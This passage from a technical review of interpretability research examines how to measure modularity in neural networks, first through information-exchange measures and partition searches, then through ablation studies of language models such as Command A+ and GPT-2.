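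Ay and Polani report that their measure gives 1 bit for the copying units and 0 for the flipping ones. But their formula gives the 1 bit only at the first step. After that, the states imposed on one unit already determine the other's, so the value falls to 0. Janzing and colleagues' measure gives 1 bit at every step.

Transfer entropy still underestimates the strength of the connection when a little noise is added. If each copy fails one time in a hundred, transfer entropy is only 0.06 bits, while the strength of the connection is 0.92 bits.

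### Which values to substitute

An intervention measures how C responds to particular substitute signals, so the result depends on which signals the researcher chooses. The 2022 proposal and Janzing and colleagues both substitute values that B takes in normal runs, at their normal frequencies. A researcher can easily do this in a neural network by shuffling B's recorded activations, so that each input gets the activation B had on some other input.

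Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, instead make every possible state equally likely, which represents complete ignorance about what B will send. A third option is channel capacity, the most information the connection could carry under any choice of frequencies.

These choices matter most for rare signals. If C copies a B that is 1 for one input in ten, the observed frequencies give 0.47 bits, while equal frequencies and channel capacity both give 1 bit. If B is 1 for one input in a thousand, the observed frequencies give only 0.01 bits. Janzing and colleagues prefer observed frequencies because they measure the influence B actually has rather than what it could have. Observed frequencies are also more practical for neural networks, because a ReLU activation has no upper limit, so "every value equally likely" has no meaning until someone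 picks a range.

#### Shuffling neurons together or separately

If B is a group of neurons, a researcher can shuffle the group's activations as a unit or shuffle each neuron separately. Suppose B has two neurons that both copy A, and C computes the XOR of the two. Shuffling them as a unit keeps their values equal, so C stays at 0 and the exchange is 0. If they are shuffled separately, their values differ half the time, and the exchange is 1 bit.

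Janzing and colleagues cut each wire separately, as if each had its own attacker who couldn't coordinate with the others. This works for measuring individual connections, but a modularity score should keep each module's activations together. In the earlier example of twin neurons whose effects on the other track always cancel, shuffling the first track as a unit preserves the cancellation and gives the correct exchange of 0. Shuffling the twins separately would break the cancellation and make two isolated tracks look connected.

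#### Combinations that never occur

Forcing B often puts a network into a state that no real input produces, which can greatly affect the result. In an example from Ay and Polani, X and Y both copy the same coin flip, so they always agree. One version of Z copies X. Another copies X when X and Y agree and picks 0 or 1 at random when they differ. The two versions behave identically in every normal run, yet the information flow from X to Z with Y held fixed is 1 bit in the first and 0.31 bits in the second. The measure by Janzing and colleagues gives 1 and 0.42 bits.

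This is a real difference in how the network is built, and only interventions can reveal it. But it is a problem for testing selection hypotheses, because training corrects a network only on states that occur. Z's behaviour when X and Y disagree may therefore be an accident of the starting weights. A score that includes this behaviour could differ between two sets of networks for reasons unrelated to the condition being tested.

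Researchers could draw substitutes only from similar inputs, such as other images with the same label. This would make the resulting states less strange, but it would also leave less exchange to measure. If the only permitted substitute is the activation B already has, the exchange is always 0. No particular degree of similarity is obviously correct. A sensible approach is to report results for both unrestricted and restricted substitutes, and to trust a comparison between networks only if both give the same ranking.

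The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do notation describes one altered world, but taking an activation from another run combines two runs of the network. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* argues that a different formalism fits this operation better.

### Weak connections

Knowing the input solves the XOR problem, but it makes weak connections count as much as strong ones. Suppose C = A + 0.001 × B. For any fixed A, each value of B gives a slightly different C, so C determines B completely and the exchange equals all the information in B, just as it would if the weight were 1.

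The six-neuron network with track weights of 1 and cross-connections of 0.25 also has this problem. If its inputs are two independent coin tosses, the exchange from the first track to the second is 2 bits, the maximum, and it is still 2 bits with cross-connections of 0.0001. It falls to 0 only when the cross-connections are exactly 0. The averaged denominator alone gives the same results, because the second track contains its own input. The published formula gives infinity.

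Goldfeld and colleagues found the same difficulty in measuring information between a network's input and its layers, and the solution is again to add noise or sort activations into bins. Suppose B's activation has a normal distribution, and the researcher adds noise to C that is one tenth as large as B's typical variation. If the rest of C's input is known, a weight of 1 carries 3.3 bits, a weight of 0.25 carries 1.4 bits, and a weight of 0.01 carries 0.007 bits. These results are reasonable, but they depend on the amount of noise, so scores from two networks are comparable only if the noise is the same relative to the activations of the neurons that receive it.

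Limited data causes a further error. In a module of 20 neurons, almost every input gives a different set of activations. If a researcher runs 10,000 inputs and uses each recorded set once as the forced value of B, every forced value appears next to a single value of C. Counting frequencies then gives log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, even if no connection exists. The researcher has to combine each forced value with many inputs, and testing every combination would take 100 million runs. The team planned to treat the training data as the whole population instead of a sample. That removes one source of error, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs.

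### From pairs of neurons to modules

Adding up the exchange between individual neurons doesn't give the exchange between modules. Janzing and colleagues show this with a bit that is sent along three wires to a receiver, which takes the majority value. Cutting any one wire has no effect because the other two still carry the same value, so each wire has a strength of 0. The three wires together have a strength of 1 bit.

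*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) builds this kind of redundancy into an artificial system of 24 components. In three pairs, each component can replace the other, so disabling one has little effect but disabling both removes the function. Another three pairs contribute only while both components are active. Testing the components one at a time can't show either arrangement correctly.

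Adding up the strengths of individual connections can also give too large a total. In the XOR case, the connections from A and from B each have a strength of 1 bit, which sums to 2 bits, but their combined strength is only 1 bit. If one neuron sends the same bit to a hundred others, Janzing and colleagues count 100 bits, one for each connection. The repaired 2022 formula treats the hundred receivers as a single module and gives 1 bit. For modularity, 1 bit seems better, because otherwise copying a neuron inside the receiving module would increase the measured exchange.

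*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) warns against interpreting the strength of a connection as the source's own contribution to the target, which Janzing and colleagues did not intend it to measure. A neuron that only passes on what it receives can have a strong connection to its target while adding nothing of its own.

#### Signals in both directions

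The formula measures exchange in one direction, but modules in a network with several layers can send signals both ways. For example, B might have neurons in layers 1 and 3, and C might have one in layer 2. If C's neuron copies B's layer 1 neuron, and B's layer 3 neuron copies C's neuron, one bit goes from B to C and back.

Forcing all of B shows that B sends 1 bit to C, but it overwrites C's reply to B. Forcing C shows that C sends 1 bit to B. Adding the two directions gives 2 bits, and taking the larger gives 1. The sum is probably the better choice if modularity is about how much modules communicate, because a module that sends to another and receives a reply depends on it more than one that only sends. The team recognised the problem of modules that span several layers but did not solve it.

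### A score for the whole network

The team also sketched how to get from exchange to modularity. The researcher divides the network into two parts in every possible way and measures the exchange for each split. The split with the least exchange gives the two modules, and the score is:

Modularity = average exchange over all splits / smallest exchange over all splits

A high score means that the network has one boundary with much less traffic across it than usual.

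A network of n neurons can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 524,287 for twenty neurons and about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ for a thousand. Testing every split of the twenty-neuron network on 10,000 inputs, with only one altered run per input in each direction, would take more than ten billion runs. The team knew this would require far too much computation for real networks, but wanted to find the right definition first.

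The score is also undefined for exactly the networks that should be perfectly modular. If a network consists of two isolated parts, the smallest exchange is 0, and the score divides by it. When the parts are nearly isolated, the score is unreliable, because a measurement error that changes the smallest exchange from 0.002 to 0.001 bits doubles the score. Dividing the smallest exchange by the average instead avoids both problems. This ratio is 0 for isolated parts and 1 if all splits have the same exchange.

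The score also favours lopsided splits. A single on/off neuron can send or receive at most 1 bit, while ten neurons can send 10. Suppose a network of twenty such neurons has no modules, and the two parts of any split exchange one bit for each neuron in the smaller part. The smallest exchange is 1 bit, when one neuron is split off, and the average is 8.2 bits, so the network gets a score of 8.2. With a hundred neurons, the score would be 46, so larger networks would look more modular even if none of them had any modules.

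The team said that the score needed a weighting for lopsided splits but didn't specify one. Dividing each exchange by the number of neurons in the smaller part gives this example a score of 1 at any size. But a neuron that never activates exchanges nothing with the rest, so splitting it off still gives a score of 0, and the network appears perfectly modular. Researchers would have to remove inactive neurons first, and nearly inactive ones would still distort the score.

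### The same search in integrated information theory

Consciousness researchers have worked on this search for much longer. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how much more information a system generates as a whole than its parts generate separately. Calculating this amount requires finding the partition of the system that loses the least information, known as the minimum information partition.

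Balduzzi and Tononi illustrate integrated information with four on/off elements in two pairs. The members of each pair copy each other, and nothing connects the pairs. The whole system generates 4 bits and each pair generates 2 bits by itself, so the integrated information is 0. Splitting both pairs instead loses 4 bits, so the result depends on the choice of partition as well as the choice of measure.

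Integrated information is low when a system splits easily, so it is roughly the opposite of modularity. *Information integration in large brain networks* (Toker and Sommer, 2019) found low values in strongly modular simulated networks. The theory uses the loss at the weakest boundary directly instead of dividing by it, so the measure is still defined when modules are perfectly separate and the loss is zero.

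*Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) explains that an uncorrected search for a partition is biased toward very small parts, because two parts can't share more information than the smaller one contains. For two parts, Balduzzi and Tononi correct for this by dividing the loss by the number of bits the smaller part could hold. They use the corrected loss only to choose the partition, then report the uncorrected loss.

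*Measuring Integrated Information* avoids the correction by considering only splits into equal halves. *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network* avoids the search altogether by separating the system into single units. Neither shortcut suits modularity, because a split into equal halves would miss a module of five neurons in a network of twenty, and a split into single units doesn't reveal any modules.

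#### Faster searches

For some measures, Queyranne's algorithm can quickly find the best split without trying them all. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) shows that this works for mutual information because it is submodular, meaning that adding a neuron to a group never makes more difference than adding it to a smaller group within that group. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) shows that the algorithm also works well for two measures that aren't submodular, and that it makes the search practical for brain recordings with around 100 channels.

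These results don't hold for every corrected measure. Toker and Sommer tested the algorithm on 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 nodes, using a measure corrected for size, and compared its splits with those from an exhaustive search. The algorithm found the best split in only 3 networks, and in 49 it split off a single node. Spectral clustering of the correlations between nodes found the best split in 95.

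This is encouraging for the team's plan to search with a measure that takes little compute and check the results with one that takes more. But Toker and Sommer estimated integrated information from recorded activity, not from interventions, so both measures used the same kind of data. In the network that counts ducks and shadows, the correlations come from the images, so clustering based on those correlations might not find the boundary with the least information exchange. Spectral clustering also did worse on recordings from two monkeys, finding the best split in 113 of 224 sets of 14 electrodes.

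Near-ties are also a problem in larger networks. Toker and Sommer split simulated networks into two disconnected halves, then searched for the division between them. With 300 nodes, the partitions they found were similar to the true one in only 10 of 40 networks, although the average difference in corrected integrated information was below 0.001 bits. A search can therefore estimate the smallest exchange well and still identify the wrong modules.

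### Cheaper substitutes

The team suggested sampling splits to estimate the average exchange, using a genetic algorithm to look for the smallest, and replacing most interventions with something that takes less computation. They were particularly interested in the dimension of the interface between two parts, meaning the number of independent ways activity in one part can affect the other. For example, if a hundred neurons affect the other part only through their sum, the interface has one dimension despite the hundred connections. The team thought second derivatives of the network's output might be used to find this number.

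*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) develops a similar idea based on weight changes that leave a network's behaviour the same. If two modules don't interact, making such changes in one doesn't restrict which can be made in the other. Each neuron through which one module affects another adds a restriction, and stronger connections restrict more.

The paper derives a rule for adding up connections of different strengths. The rule ignores any increase in error below a cutoff ε, so a connection of weight w counts as log(w/√ε), or as 0 if w is below √ε. With ε = 0.0001, two connections of weight 0.1 count as much as one of weight 1. In Q and n-cut, the two together would count a fifth as much as the one. The paper proposes looking for the partition with the smallest total for connections between modules.

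It presents this as a rough starting point, since the derivation assumes that connections restrict the network independently of each other. As stated, the rule also shares n-cut's flaw, because putting the whole network into one module gives a total of 0. The rule covers signals in only one direction, though a footnote describes how to add the other.

An experiment at Goodfire gives a reason for caution about substitutes based on derivatives. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner divided the weights of 20 small networks into components and tried to group the components into known mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping components that matter on the same inputs scored 0.99. Grouping by K-FAC, an approximation to the curvature of the error, scored 0.25, and grouping by a measure based on the gradients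 of the outputs scored −0.01.

The ranking changed on 27 artificial cases with planted groups, where output gradients scored 0.36, K-FAC scored 0.31, and coactivation was no better than chance. Mayner grouped components of weights and didn't measure exchange, so this isn't a direct test of the team's suggestion. But it shows that a substitute can work on one set of networks and fail on another, so researchers have to check it against real interventions each time.

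### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have tested the 2022 formula or the whole-network score on trained neural networks. The closest work is *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023), which defines relay information as the amount of information that a group of neurons passes on from the inputs to the outputs. Hintze and Adami combine this measure with a greedy search, which takes the best-looking step each time, to identify modules in trained networks. They also found that groups that relay more information matter more for the network's function. But relay information doesn't measure exchange between groups, so two modules could each relay a lot of information whether or not they exchange any with each other.

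A first test could use a network of twelve neurons, which has only 2,047 splits. A researcher could measure the exchange across all of them without the faster searches, trying several choices of substitute values and noise. This could show whether the repaired formula finds modules deliberately built into the network, and whether it still does so when the inputs are correlated.

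## Removing parts to see what fails

Measures of information exchange show how much the parts of a network communicate, but not what each part does. To find that out, researchers usually ablate a part, which means removing its contribution and checking which of the network's abilities suffer. If a language model loses its grammar but can still do arithmetic, the missing part probably matters more for grammar than for arithmetic. Ablation takes far less computation than a search over all partitions, so researchers have used it on some of the largest open models. Two studies from 2026 reached almost opposite conclusions, largely because they ablated different parts, tested different abilities and used different rules for what counts as a module.

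### Ablation and double dissociation

The part removed can be a neuron, a weight, a larger block or a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of activations. A researcher who removes a neuron has to choose a value to replace its activation. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input. In counterfactual ablation, that other input is almost the same as the original but has a different correct answer.

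An ablation is selective if it harms the ability that the part supposedly serves (on-target harm) much more than other abilities (off-target harm). In the six-neuron network with track weights of 1 and cross-connection weights of 0.25, both outputs are 1.56 when both inputs are 1. Setting h₁ to zero lowers y₁ by 1.25 and y₂ by 0.31, so the off-target harm is a quarter of the on-target harm.

If removing one part of a network harms one task and spares another, that is only weak evidence that the tasks rely on separate parts, because the harmed task may simply be more fragile. Random damage could ruin long division and spare counting even if the same neurons do both. Researchers look for a double dissociation, in which removing part 1 harms function A and spares B, while removing part 2 harms B and spares A. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example from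 brain injuries, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Cognitive scientists later damaged artificial networks to study how such impairments arise, as Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) recount in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*.

Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't prove that two parts have separate functions. Suppose ability A gets 60% of its signal from part 1 and 40% from part 2, ability B gets the reverse, and each ability works as long as at least half its signal remains. Removing part 1 then destroys A and leaves B intact, and removing part 2 does the opposite. This is a perfect double dissociation in accuracy, even though both parts contribute to both abilities.

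Psychologists have made the same objection. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that distributed networks can produce double dissociations without separable components. In *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, a memory model without separate verbal and spatial modules fitted a double dissociation between verbal and spatial tasks.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of attention heads (parallel units of the attention mechanism) whose removal makes a language model's output resemble Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Even when heads that tied in both rankings were excluded, the Broca's and Wernicke's sets shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance.

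### Separate functions and separate signals

Measuring modularity by ablation and by information exchange can give different results for the same network. Suppose two isolated subnetworks each supply half of every output. They exchange no information, but removing either one harms all the network's abilities equally. This network is perfectly modular if judged by communication between its parts, but not modular at all if judged by their functions.

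Two parts of a network can have different functions without showing a double dissociation, which requires each part to keep working without the other. For example, one part might recognise digits and pass them to another part that adds them. Removing the adder spares recognition, but removing the recogniser ruins both abilities.

Parts can also communicate even when removing one of them leaves the output unchanged. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, which saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one part of a network can strongly affect a second part that affects the output, although removing the first leaves the output unchanged. An ablation test that measures only the output would miss the signal between the parts,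 which a measure of exchange would detect.

### Trained masks and lesions

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules among individual weights, since one neuron can take part in several computations through different weights. They trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. Then they used one part of the task to train a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to keep. The mask's training rewarded correct answers and penalised keeping weights, so the final mask should keep only the weights needed for that part of the task. They ruled out fractional values because rescaling the weights could create a function that the network didn't already have.

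An inverted mask removes exactly the weights that the original mask keeps. If the network then fails at one task but still performs another, the removed weights were necessary only for the first. Csordás and colleagues note that this test works only when the tasks use entirely separate weights. If both tasks need the same input layer, the inverted mask removes that layer and both tasks fail, even if they share no weights after it.

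One task was to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut its accuracy from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum cut its accuracy to 2% and left the first at 99%. This is an almost perfect double dissociation, but the network had learned addition twice instead of reusing one adder.

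When networks had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that how many weights two tasks share depends more on the location of their inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks are. A double dissociation may therefore separate sources of data rather than kinds of computation, which is a problem for later studies whose domains differ in vocabulary as well as in reasoning.

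The method also worked on image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on photographs from all classes but one, and the network's accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but hardly at all on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, it mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. However, training a mask is itself a form of learning, and a large network contains so many subnetworks that training may find one whose solution the network doesn't normally use. Training masks on networks with random weights would show how often this happens.

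Hod and colleagues also removed parts of image classifiers, but they used the groups from their clustering instead of searching for groups that serve a given function. In VGG-16, groups based on weights had a Fisher statistic of 2.54 for lost accuracy, compared with 0.98 expected by chance. This means that unusually many of these groups were more important to the network than random ones.

The harm was rarely specific to particular classes. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the class that lost the most accuracy and the one that lost the least. In VGG-16 the Fisher statistic for this gap was only 0.49, and the effect measure was below 1 for every network and clustering method they tested. This is compatible with the results from trained masks, because a network can have weights that matter for only one class even if clustering doesn't put them in the same group.

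### Four domains in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models separate abilities that rely on different networks in the human brain. The study used six models (24 to 123 billion parameters) and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

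To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues gave each neuron a score:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and each unit adds 0.5 to the preference, the score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. The score approximates the effect of swapping the neuron's activation and doesn't require a separate run for every neuron. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

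They then computed the overlap between tasks, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across domains. For sets of equal size, this means two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks from different domains share about 6%. Random sets of this size would share 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains overlap far more than expected by chance.

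The ablation test replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task while the model performed another task. The replacement values came from the second task's alternative prompt, a method called counterfactual ablation. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the results by domain.

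| Domain | Tasks | Harm to other tasks in the domain | Harm to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The headline average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average harm within domains would be 19.1 points. Many of these tasks are close variants of each other, such as the same sums in digits and in words, so some of the overlap within domains comes from testing nearly the same ability twice. For social reasoning, the difference between harm within and across domains wasn't statistically significant.

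Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could explain the grouping even if the model doesn't reason separately about each domain. To check this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Prompt similarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

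The same overlap analysis was run on GPT-2, a much smaller model that could do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across domains, and only 1.57 times with language left out. The six large models had ratios between 3.5 and 5.9. The difference shows that the method doesn't find four domains in every model. It is weaker evidence that the domains come from reasoning, because the method identifies neurons behind a change of answer, and GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair.

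Han and colleagues conclude that models develop the same modular organisation as the brain, and infer that this organisation doesn't require the brain's energy limits. The ablations support a separation between language and formal reasoning, but the evidence for separate physical and social modules is weaker.

### Six families of experts in Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested Command A+, a mixture-of-experts model with 218 billion parameters. In each layer, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to 8 of 128 experts, and one further expert is always active. Salomone and colleagues defined six families of 16 experts, based on which experts the router favours for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, maths, code and general questions. They fixed the families and their supposed functions before the first ablation, so they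 could not pick families that happened to work.

They removed a family of experts by barring the router from choosing them. To count as a module, a family had to pass two tests. First, its on-target harm had to exceed the harm from removing 16 random experts by more than chance variation would explain. Second, its worst off-target harm could be at most one third of its on-target harm. The comparison with random experts matters because any large ablation does some damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses a random ablation for the same reason.

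The table shows the increase in the model's error at predicting text, in nats. An increase of 1 nat means that the probability the model gives the correct token is divided by about 2.7. The lenient rule judges each family by its measured values. The strict rule uses the low end of the 95% confidence interval for on-target harm and the high end of the interval for off-target harm.

| Family | On-target harm | Limit from random experts | Worst off-target harm | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
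|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Three families pass the lenient rule, but Spanish passes by only 0.002 nats and code fails by 0.009, so a slightly different threshold would change the count. When Salomone and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model's full-precision weights instead of compressed ones, Spanish failed the lenient rule and Arabic was still the only family to pass the strict one.

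The results also depend on the test material and the measure used. Removing the Spanish experts had a selective effect on a set of standard passages, but on Wikipedia articles it harmed Arabic more than Spanish. Removing the maths experts had a selective effect on the model's error on written solutions, but not on the number of correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.16 on maths problems and by 0.11 on general questions. Removing the code experts didn't change accuracy on 60 programming problems, but it raised the error on the text of the problems by 1.29 nats.

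Salomone and colleagues conclude that apparent modularity mostly disappears under careful testing. This is too strong for some of the families. Maths has a slightly lower ratio of off-target to on-target harm than Arabic (0.22 against 0.24), and fails the strict rule only because its estimates are less certain. Counting answers gives the contrary result, but this is based on 25 maths problems, so a drop of 0.16 is four problems. Arabic clearly passes, Chinese clearly fails, and maths, code and Spanish remain undecided.

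The method may also have missed some modules. Salomone and colleagues identify families by expert number and mask those numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in the next. A family chosen this way could mix relevant experts with irrelevant ones. They checked their method on Qwen3, a model in which others had found separate experts for languages and tasks. However, they report only which experts the router chooses in Qwen3, and these results don't show that the ablation test would detect a module.

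### Why the two studies disagree

One difference is the size of the parts. Han and colleagues replaced 0.1% of a model's neurons, while Salomone and colleagues removed 16 of 128 experts, or 12.5%. Size affects the results even within a single model. When Han and colleagues increased the share of neurons replaced in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.05% to 5%, the harm within domains fell from 13 to 2.6 times the harm across domains. At 5%, the average off-target harm was 39% of the on-target harm, so this model would fail the one-third rule.

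The studies also selected parts differently. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas Salomone and colleagues identified families of experts from the router's choices. Salomone and colleagues found that how heavily an expert is used doesn't predict how much it matters or how selective it is. Masking up to 32 of the experts used most in every domain lowered accuracy on general questions by only about 0.11.

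Han and colleagues average the off-target harm over all tasks in other domains, while Salomone and colleagues use the worst case. All four of Han and colleagues' domains pass the one-third rule on average harm, with ratios between 0.02 and 0.26. If the rule applies to the worst-affected domain instead, language and formal reasoning still pass, but at least one of physical and social reasoning fails.

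If no ablation raises another domain's average accuracy, the published averages show that ablating physical or social neurons, or both, harms the other of these two domains by more than the limit. Language loses only 0.4 points on average when other domains' neurons are ablated, so little of the harm from the physical and social ablations can fall there. If physical and social reasoning stayed within the limit for each other, the rest of the harm would have to fall on formal reasoning. Its losses from the two ablations would then total at least 7.1 points, but its published average allows at most 5.5.

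The choice of domains probably matters most. Han and colleagues put maths and code in one domain, so damage to maths from removing code neurons counts as evidence for modularity, whereas Salomone and colleagues treat them as separate functions, so the same damage counts against it. Salomone and colleagues also treat Arabic, Spanish and Chinese as three functions, while Han and colleagues' language tasks are all in English. A model with one module for formal reasoning and another for language, with no finer divisions, could pass Han and colleagues' tests but fail most of the tests used on Command A+. Running the 46 tasks on Command A+ would help separate the effect of the choice of domains from the effect of which parts are removed.

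### Languages and school subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, compared broad and narrow domains within the same three models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One set of domains was English, Spanish, Chinese and code, and the other was four groups of school and university subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. For each neuron, they computed the share of its average activity that came from each domain, where 25% means no preference. They then measured the harm from zeroing the 2% of neurons that most favoured a domain, and subtracted the harm caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons.

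None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one subject. Zeroing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points and on the others by 3 to 8. When the domains were languages and code, about 1% of neurons exceeded the 60% threshold. Zeroing a domain's neurons raised the error there by 1.8 to 3.4 nats on average and hardly changed it elsewhere.

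A simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy. The models therefore represent the subject without having a separable part for it, which is another reason not to infer modules from activations. Overlap between sets of neurons is also a poor guide to modularity. The sets for different subjects overlapped by at most 1.6%, almost as little as the sets for languages, but removing them did much less selective damage.

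Armstrong and colleagues propose that separable parts form only where kinds of training data use different tokens, as Chinese and English do. This fits the success with Arabic in Command A+ but not the failure with Chinese. It also conflicts with Han and colleagues' finding that kinds of reasoning in the same language separate to some degree. Han and colleagues used larger models and chose neurons by their effect on answers rather than by their activity, and either difference could explain the conflict. Armstrong and colleagues also measured accuracy for subjects but prediction error for languages, so the size of the contrast is hard to judge. They didn't vary the training data, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

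### The replacement value

No replacement value is neutral for every neuron. Mueller considers zero unprincipled unless a unit's resting value is 0. The mean can be just as unnatural. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which no input produces.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The midpoint, 3, contains no information about which is which. They define the dose of a replacement value v as

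λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the activation on the counterpart minus the activation on the original. A dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the counterpart's activation. For the true statement Δ is −2, so replacing the activation with 0 gives a dose of −3. This doesn't remove the signal "true" but replaces it with an exaggerated "false". For the false statement, zero ablation gives a dose of +3 and makes the correct signal stronger. The same ablation could therefore harm the model on true statements and help it on false ones.

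Han and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell shows the accuracy lost within the domain, followed by the accuracy lost in other domains.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
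| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Counterfactual, mean and zero ablation all do more harm within domains than across them, which supports the general finding. But counterfactual ablation does two to eight times as much harm within domains as the other two methods, because it supplies misleading information rather than just removing information. The conclusion about social reasoning also depends on the method, since the average off-target harm for social reasoning is less than a third of the on-target harm with counterfactual and mean ablation, but 40% with zero ablation.

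Counterfactual ablation can also miss shared functions. The prompts 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 have the same grammar, so a neuron that processes grammar has nearly the same activation on both. Swapping its activation changes almost nothing, even if the model needs the neuron to read the sum. This partly explains why ablating language neurons this way does so little harm to arithmetic. Mean and zero ablation don't have this problem, and ablating language neurons with them also does little harm to other domains, which makes the separation of language much more convincing.

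Salomone and colleagues used a different kind of replacement, in which they prevented the router from choosing certain experts. The router then sends each token to its next choice, so the resulting harm shows how much worse the substitutes are rather than how much the original experts contributed.

### Backup parts

Removing one part at a time can miss a cause. Mueller distinguishes two such cases with a standard example from philosophy. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's breaks the bottle only if Suzy doesn't throw.

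Preemption can occur with only two neurons. Suppose the input x is 1, h₁ copies x, h₂ computes ReLU(x − h₁), and the output is h₁ + h₂. Normally h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. Removing h₁ raises h₂ to 1, so the output stays the same. Removing h₂ alone also leaves the output unchanged, so h₂ looks like a dead neuron. The output falls to 0 only when both are removed, which shows that either neuron can produce the output without the other.

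Transformers have backups of this kind. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". Removing all three changes the model's margin for the right name, normally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

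Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the known main attention heads first, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than it did before. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but the researcher must already know which main components to remove.

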